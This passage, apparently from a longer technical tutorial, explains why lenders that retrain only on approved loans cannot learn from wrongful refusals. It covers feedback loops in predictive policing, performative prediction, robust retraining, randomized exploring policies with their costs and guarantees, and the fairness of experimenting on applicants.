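| Worst-case training | Yes | No, but needs a limit on unrecorded influence | Moves predictions towards one half, which can lead to more refusals |

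## Does retraining help, and must some likely rejects be accepted?

A lender makes new loans every month and can retrain its model on them. Whether this helps depends on who gets the new loans, and a lender that follows its model strictly lends only to people the model already rates highly.

### How a strict rule stays strict

Suppose the lender in the running example used to lend to all high scorers, half of A's low scorers and none of B's. As before, a logistic model with one term for the score and one for the group predicts a repayment probability of 0.5 for every low scorer. The lender requires 0.7, so it now refuses all 350 low scorers. Over the next month it lends only to the 650 high scorers, who repay at the expected rate of 0.9. If the lender retrains on the old and new records together, the prediction for low scorers stays at 0.5, however many times it repeats the process. The lender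 therefore continues to forgo a profit of 15 on B's low scorers for every 1,000 applicants.

Kilbertus and colleagues put this in general form in their Proposition 2. Let W(π) be the set of applicants whom a policy π rejects. An update takes the current policy and the records of accepted cases and returns a new policy. It is "non-exploring" if the new policy accepts nobody whom the old one rejected:

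W(πₜ) ⊆ W(πₜ₊₁).

The formula printed in the paper has this inclusion the wrong way round, but the verbal definition and the proof both need this version. Suppose the first policy is too strict, so that it rejects everyone the optimal policy π∗ rejects and some others as well. If update t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ, then after T updates

Pr[π_T ≠ π∗] ≥ 1 − (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_T₋₁).

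As long as every update is non-exploring, the set of rejected applicants can only grow, so it always includes the people whom the first policy wrongly rejected. The lender can reach π∗ only if at least one update explores, which has probability at most the sum of the δs, a bound that does not involve the number of loans.

The result depends almost entirely on the premise. If each update has a 1% chance of accepting somebody the lender used to reject, the bound falls to zero after 100 updates. Some ordinary updates also violate the premise. In the credit-score simulation by Kilbertus and colleagues, banks that had lent only to very high scorers went on to accept almost everybody. The simulation stopped after one update, but such a bank would soon have outcomes for nearly every score and could find the right cut-off. Getting those outcomes would be expensive. In the running example, lending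 to everyone for one round earns 105, compared with 130 from lending to high scorers alone.

Retraining therefore corrects mistaken acceptances, which show up as defaults, but not mistaken refusals, because the lender never sees whether those applicants would have repaid. An unlucky sample can exclude a group permanently, and small groups are more likely to have one. With only 15 loans to B's low scorers, the lender has a 16% chance, as calculated earlier, of wrongly judging them unprofitable. Under strict retraining, it then makes them no further loans that could correct the error. This can happen even if the lender treats both groups the same way.

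### What Corollary 3 can mean

Kilbertus and colleagues apply the proposition to "error-based" learning algorithms, which change a decision rule only when it makes errors on the training cases. According to their Corollary 3, a non-optimal threshold policy with zero error under P will never converge to π∗ under such an algorithm.

Taken literally, the corollary covers no policy. A policy with zero error under P accepts everyone who would repay and refuses everyone who would default. No policy can earn more than that, so this policy is optimal, and the corollary excludes optimal policies.

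The zero-error premise is useful if it means zero error on the accepted cases. This fits the proof, which counts errors over the records. If a lender is so cautious that all its borrowers repay, an error-based algorithm cannot reduce its measured error by changing the rule, however many good applicants the lender refuses. This problem is real, but it arises only if no borrower defaults and the algorithm starts from the old rule. In the running example, the first condition fails because a tenth of high scorers default. Without the second, a model trained from scratch on borrowers who all repaid would probably predict repayment for everyone.

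Kilbertus and colleagues give gradient-boosted trees as an example of an error-based method, but with the usual log loss, boosted trees keep adjusting their probabilities after they have classified every training case correctly. The paper's conclusion that learning with strict thresholds is "guaranteed to fail" is therefore too strong. Such learning can fail forever, but whether it does depends on how the model extrapolates.

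### From predictive policing to performative prediction

Researchers had already described similar loops in policing. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur. It marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots, and the arrests police then made there became new training data. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) used a mathematical model to prove that such a system can keep sending police to the same places whatever the true crime rates are. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but do not remove it, though changing the system's inputs lets it learn the true rates. This loop differs from the lender's because police attention adds to the records of the places it selects, whereas a lender's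 refusal leaves no outcome to record.

The October 2026 paper on performative prediction by Valdrighi and colleagues gives a starker example, the two-point population described earlier, in which everyone would repay. A lender that starts at θ = 0 accepts everybody and stays at θ = 0, because that is also the best fit to the resulting data. A lender that starts at any positive θ moves to the maximum, B, when it retrains, and stays there, so it keeps refusing the nine tenths of people with x = −1.

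The failure depends heavily on the model class having no intercept (constant term). With an intercept b, the score becomes b + θx instead of θx, and the class contains predictors arbitrarily close to the truth. Much standard software penalises the slope θ but not the intercept. Given only borrowers with x = 1, it would set the slope to zero and raise b, and the lender would accept everyone in the next round. Allowing negative values of θ without an intercept would not help, because a lender with a positive θ would still move to B. The example does not show how often retraining goes this wrong.

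Valdrighi and colleagues propose a robust form of retraining that keeps rejected applicants in the objective. The lender supplies a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) for each rejected applicant's repayment probability, and the training loss for that applicant is a smooth upper bound on the worst expected loss within those limits. Accepted applicants contribute their ordinary loss. For logistic regression, the distance between the model this produces and the one that complete outcomes would produce is at most

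(R/γ) · E[(1 − D) · (u(X) − l(X))],

where D is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a rejected one, R limits the size of the features and γ measures the curvature of the loss. The bound is small if the lender rejects few people or can set narrow limits. Valdrighi and colleagues also show that repeated robust updates stay within a bounded distance of the model they are aiming for, but they don't prove that the updates settle down.

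To narrow the limits, the method assumes that repayment probability changes by at most L per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If L is 0.15 and applicants with one set of features repay at a rate of 0.5, then applicants one unit away must repay at a rate between 0.35 and 0.65.

In a simulated credit market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, robust retraining had almost as low a loss as a lender that saw every outcome. Retraining on accepted cases from the last three rounds did almost exactly as well as retraining on those from the latest round alone, so a longer history did not make up for the missing outcomes.

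The robust method's weak point is that the accepted cases cannot determine L. Two populations can be identical for everyone a strict cut-off accepts but differ for everyone it rejects. The method therefore needs either an expert's bound on L or some applicants accepted at random. The main runs used the correct value of L. In a further test, the researchers estimated L from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants and got 0.287 instead of 0.15, but this raised the loss by only 0.001.

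The assumption also limits how much groups can differ. In this simulation, Black and white applicants with the same credit score are one unit apart, so L = 0.15 implies that their repayment probabilities differ by at most 15 percentage points. In the running example, low scorers repay at 0.5 in group A and 0.8 in group B, a difference of 30 points. A lender that applied the same assumption there would estimate the rate for B's low scorers at no more than 0.65 and continue to refuse them.

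### When people also respond to the policy

Everything so far assumes a fixed population of applicants, but a model can alter what it predicts. Performative prediction is the study of such models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from banking. Charging a higher interest rate to customers with a high predicted risk makes them more likely to default, and customers may change their payment habits to get a better score.

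The target population P then depends on the model in use, so "the best model" can mean two things. A stable model produces a population on which no other model has lower risk. An optimal model has the lowest risk when each model is evaluated on the population it would produce. If people respond mildly enough and the lender sees all outcomes, repeated retraining leads to a stable model, which may be far from optimal. Finding the optimal one usually requires learning how people would respond to many different models.

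*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees for ERM to samples and populations that respond to predictions. Its bounds weaken as predictions change more of the population, so there is a trade-off between influencing people and learning about them. A lender with selective labels has this problem as well as missing outcomes.

### Accepting some applicants the model would refuse

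A lender that wants to learn about applicants it refuses can use another lender's records, trust an expert's limits, or assume a shape for the repayment curve. Without any of these, it has to lend to some of those applicants. An exploring policy gives every kind of applicant in the target population some chance of acceptance. It need not be random, and Kilbertus and colleagues mention accepting every n-th person instead.

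Random selection does have two advantages. The lender knows each applicant's chance of acceptance, so it can apply inverse-probability weights without modelling past decisions. And if its officers can't override the draw, their unrecorded impressions can't affect who gets a loan. In the earlier example of officers who lend only to steady renters, the observed repayment rate under a random draw would have averaged 0.8, the true rate, instead of 0.95.

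By Proposition 4 of the paper, if an exploring policy collected the records, the lender can compute the expected utility of any other policy by weighting those records, and some exploring policies come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The proof constructs policies πₙ that accept everyone the optimal policy accepts, plus one in n of the rest. In the running example, lending to all of A's low scorers would lose 40, so πₙ earns 145 − 40/n, which is 141 for n = 10 and 144.6 for n = 100.

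The proposition concerns exact expected values, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner with a limited number of loans will find one of these policies. Every exploring policy in the example also falls short of 145, so a lender that wants to keep learning about everybody has to keep bearing a small cost.

Kilbertus and colleagues test two kinds of exploring policy, both of which compute a score s from the applicant's features. A logistic policy accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 88% at s = 2 and 12% at s = −2, so it sometimes turns away a promising applicant. A semi-logistic policy accepts everyone with s of at least zero, so nobody with a good score is rejected by chance, and uses the logistic probability for everyone else. Under both policies, the applicants whom the model underrates most get the fewest trial loans, because the chance of acceptance shrinks as the score falls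 and is only about one in 150 at s = −5.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a similar compromise for insurers, who learn whether a claim is fraudulent by investigating it. The insurer chooses claims to investigate at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, instead of always investigating the most suspicious ones.

### How exploring policies performed

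Kilbertus and colleagues compared their exploring policies with a strict rule that fits a logistic regression to its accepted cases and applies a cut-off. All the policies went through 200 rounds of decisions and retraining. The exploring policies adjusted their scores to increase weighted utility without first predicting outcomes.

The first two experiments used artificial populations with a single feature x. In one, the chance of a good outcome rose steadily with x, so a single cut-off was optimal. The exploring policies found that cut-off. The strict rule fitted the curve well at higher x but never received data from lower x, and it settled on the wrong cut-off. In the other, two ranges of x were worth accepting, separated by a dip in the chance of a good outcome. The exploring policies found the best single cut-off, while the strict rule settled near x = 5 and received no data on the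 good applicants beyond the dip.

Exploration had mixed effects on the gap in acceptance rates between the two groups. In the first population, the strict rule produced a larger gap than the optimal policy, and the exploring policies produced about the same gap as the optimal policy or a smaller one. In the second population, higher utility came with a larger gap.

The third experiment used the COMPAS data, with release as the decision and rearrest as the outcome. The strict rule was slightly ahead at first, but the exploring policies soon made better decisions, with smaller differences in acceptance rates between white and other defendants. It took 100 rounds of 4,096 decisions each for their gains over the strict rule to exceed what they had lost while learning. That is about 410,000 decisions, more than the number of applications LendingClub received in 2012.

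These results are encouraging but do not isolate the value of exploration. The exploring policies differed from the strict rule both in randomising and in maximising utility directly. Testing a randomised policy that still worked by prediction would have separated the two effects. In the first artificial population, accepting someone was worthwhile if the chance of a good outcome exceeded about 14%, so trial acceptances lose little utility. On the COMPAS data, all policies started from a model trained on 500 representative cases, which a lender with selective labels wouldn't have. The experiment also sampled hundreds of thousands of decisions from a few thousand defendants and treated their records as complete and accurate, though Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that those records probably suffer from selective labels too.

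### A guarantee for policies that change

A lender that explores while it retrains can still rely on the weighted form of ERM that Bibaut and colleagues developed for changing policies. Exploration may even fade, but not too quickly. Suppose that at decision t every kind of applicant has at least a t^(−β) chance of acceptance, with β between 0 and 1. If the class of predictors is not too rich, the chosen predictor's excess risk after T decisions shrinks at a rate of about

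T^(−(1−β)/2).

Decision trees of limited depth and many models with a fixed number of parameters satisfy the condition on the class. The rate reflects the number of trial acceptances, which grows roughly as T^(1−β). The error falls in proportion to one over the square root of that number, as in ordinary sampling.

At β = 1/3, a lender would make about 3,200 trial loans to the first 100,000 applicants of a doubtful kind and would need eight times as many applicants to halve the bound on its error. At β = 1/2, it would make only about 630 trial loans but would need sixteen times as many applicants. With a constant rate of exploration, four times as many would be enough. An earlier analysis of learning policies gave only a guarantee of T^(−(1/2−β)), which does not shrink as T grows when β = 1/2.

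Bibaut and colleagues tested the method on 51 classification datasets, which they turned into sequences of 100,000 decisions with exploration decaying as t^(−1/3). Weighting clearly beat unweighted ERM for linear models, which were too simple for the data, but made little difference for decision trees, which fitted better. This agrees with the earlier finding that, where there is overlap, a shifted distribution does harm mainly when the model class is too small.

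### What exploration costs and who can use it

Suppose the lender accepts all high scorers and no one else, for a utility of 130. It then also accepts a random tenth of low scorers, or 20 people from A and 15 from B. The loans to A are expected to lose 4 in total and the loans to B to earn 1.5, so the trial lowers expected utility by 2.5 for every 1,000 applicants. If the lender learns from the trial that B's low scorers repay at a rate of 0.8, it can accept all of them and earn 15 more in every later round.

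The trial may also mislead the lender. There is a 16% chance that B's 15 borrowers do badly enough to put the lender off, and a 6% chance that at least 14 of A's 20 borrowers repay. In the second case, the lender might start accepting all of A's low scorers. That would cost it 40 a round, but the defaults would soon show up in its records. The lender would have to keep exploring for several rounds to avoid the lasting mistake about B.

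The lender can earn the extra 15 only if its rule separates B's low scorers from A's. Lending to all 350 would lose 25, so a lender that ignores group membership would pay for the trial, get a more accurate average and still refuse everyone with a low score. If the groups differ by race or sex, American law bars the lender from using group membership in its decisions. The trial loans might reveal another feature that separates good risks from bad, such as rent history, but a feature that merely stands in for the group could raise the same legal objection.

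If the lender needs a repayment rate of only 0.6, the trial earns 1 instead of costing 2.5, and it reveals a gain of 10 that even a group-blind lender can collect by accepting all low scorers. The cost and value of exploration therefore depend on how far the refused applicants' repayment rate falls below the break-even rate and on how the lender is allowed to use the result.

There are few estimates of how much random decisions reduce a policy's performance in realistic settings. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, raising the share of random decisions from zero to 8% lowered the policy's score by 0.57% in one simulated world and 0.49% in another. These drops are small, but the benchmark did not evaluate the full effect on cash collected, and a random choice between ways of pursuing a debt may do less damage than a loan to someone who can't repay it.

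### Is it fair to experiment on applicants?

The lender's loss of 2.5 doesn't include harm to the borrowers. Of the 35 people who get trial loans, about 13 will default, ten from A and three from B. A default can lead to fees, debt collection and a damaged credit file. When a lender makes a loan it expects to fail in order to collect data, it exposes the borrower to these harms for the benefit of itself and later applicants.

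In court, releasing a defendant whom a judge considers dangerous may harm someone else, and a logistic policy would also detain some defendants whom the model rates as safe. Kilbertus and colleagues say that the ethics of chance decisions in criminal justice need broader discussion, and they leave how to explore ethically to future research.

Refusing to experiment also harms people, though less visibly. Of every 1,000 applicants, the lender's strict rule turns away 220 low scorers who would have repaid, including 120 from group B, or 60% of that group. The trial would give about 22 of the 220 a loan. Without it, the lender repeats the same refusals in the next round and never learns that they were mistakes, and the people it refused have no new repayments to show anyone else.

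Another objection to chance decisions is that two applicants with identical records can get different answers. A strict rule treats both alike, but it may be wrong about both. The objection is strongest against a logistic policy, which can deny a loan to someone a strict rule would have accepted. If a lender keeps the strict rule and adds random acceptances, the applicants who lose the draw would have been rejected anyway.

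Some evidence suggests that the public dislikes experiments in themselves. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the "A/B illusion", reported by Meyer and colleagues, in which people object to a randomised comparison of two policies although they would accept either policy for everyone. Mazar and colleagues later ran one direct replication and six variations, and concluded that this aversion "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the direct replication reproduced the effect and that the variations changed the original scenarios in several ways. The dispute is only loosely relevant to lending, where one option is a refusal and few applicants would be as happy with that as with a loan.

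Bibaut and colleagues say experiments of this kind should meet the standards for ordinary randomised trials, including informed consent and a favourable balance of risks and benefits for every option. A lender could partly meet these standards by telling borrowers that a loan is a trial. It could also take on more of the risk itself by making trial loans small or by not reporting defaults on them to credit bureaus. But small loans are less informative, because someone who repays 200 dollars might not repay 20,000.
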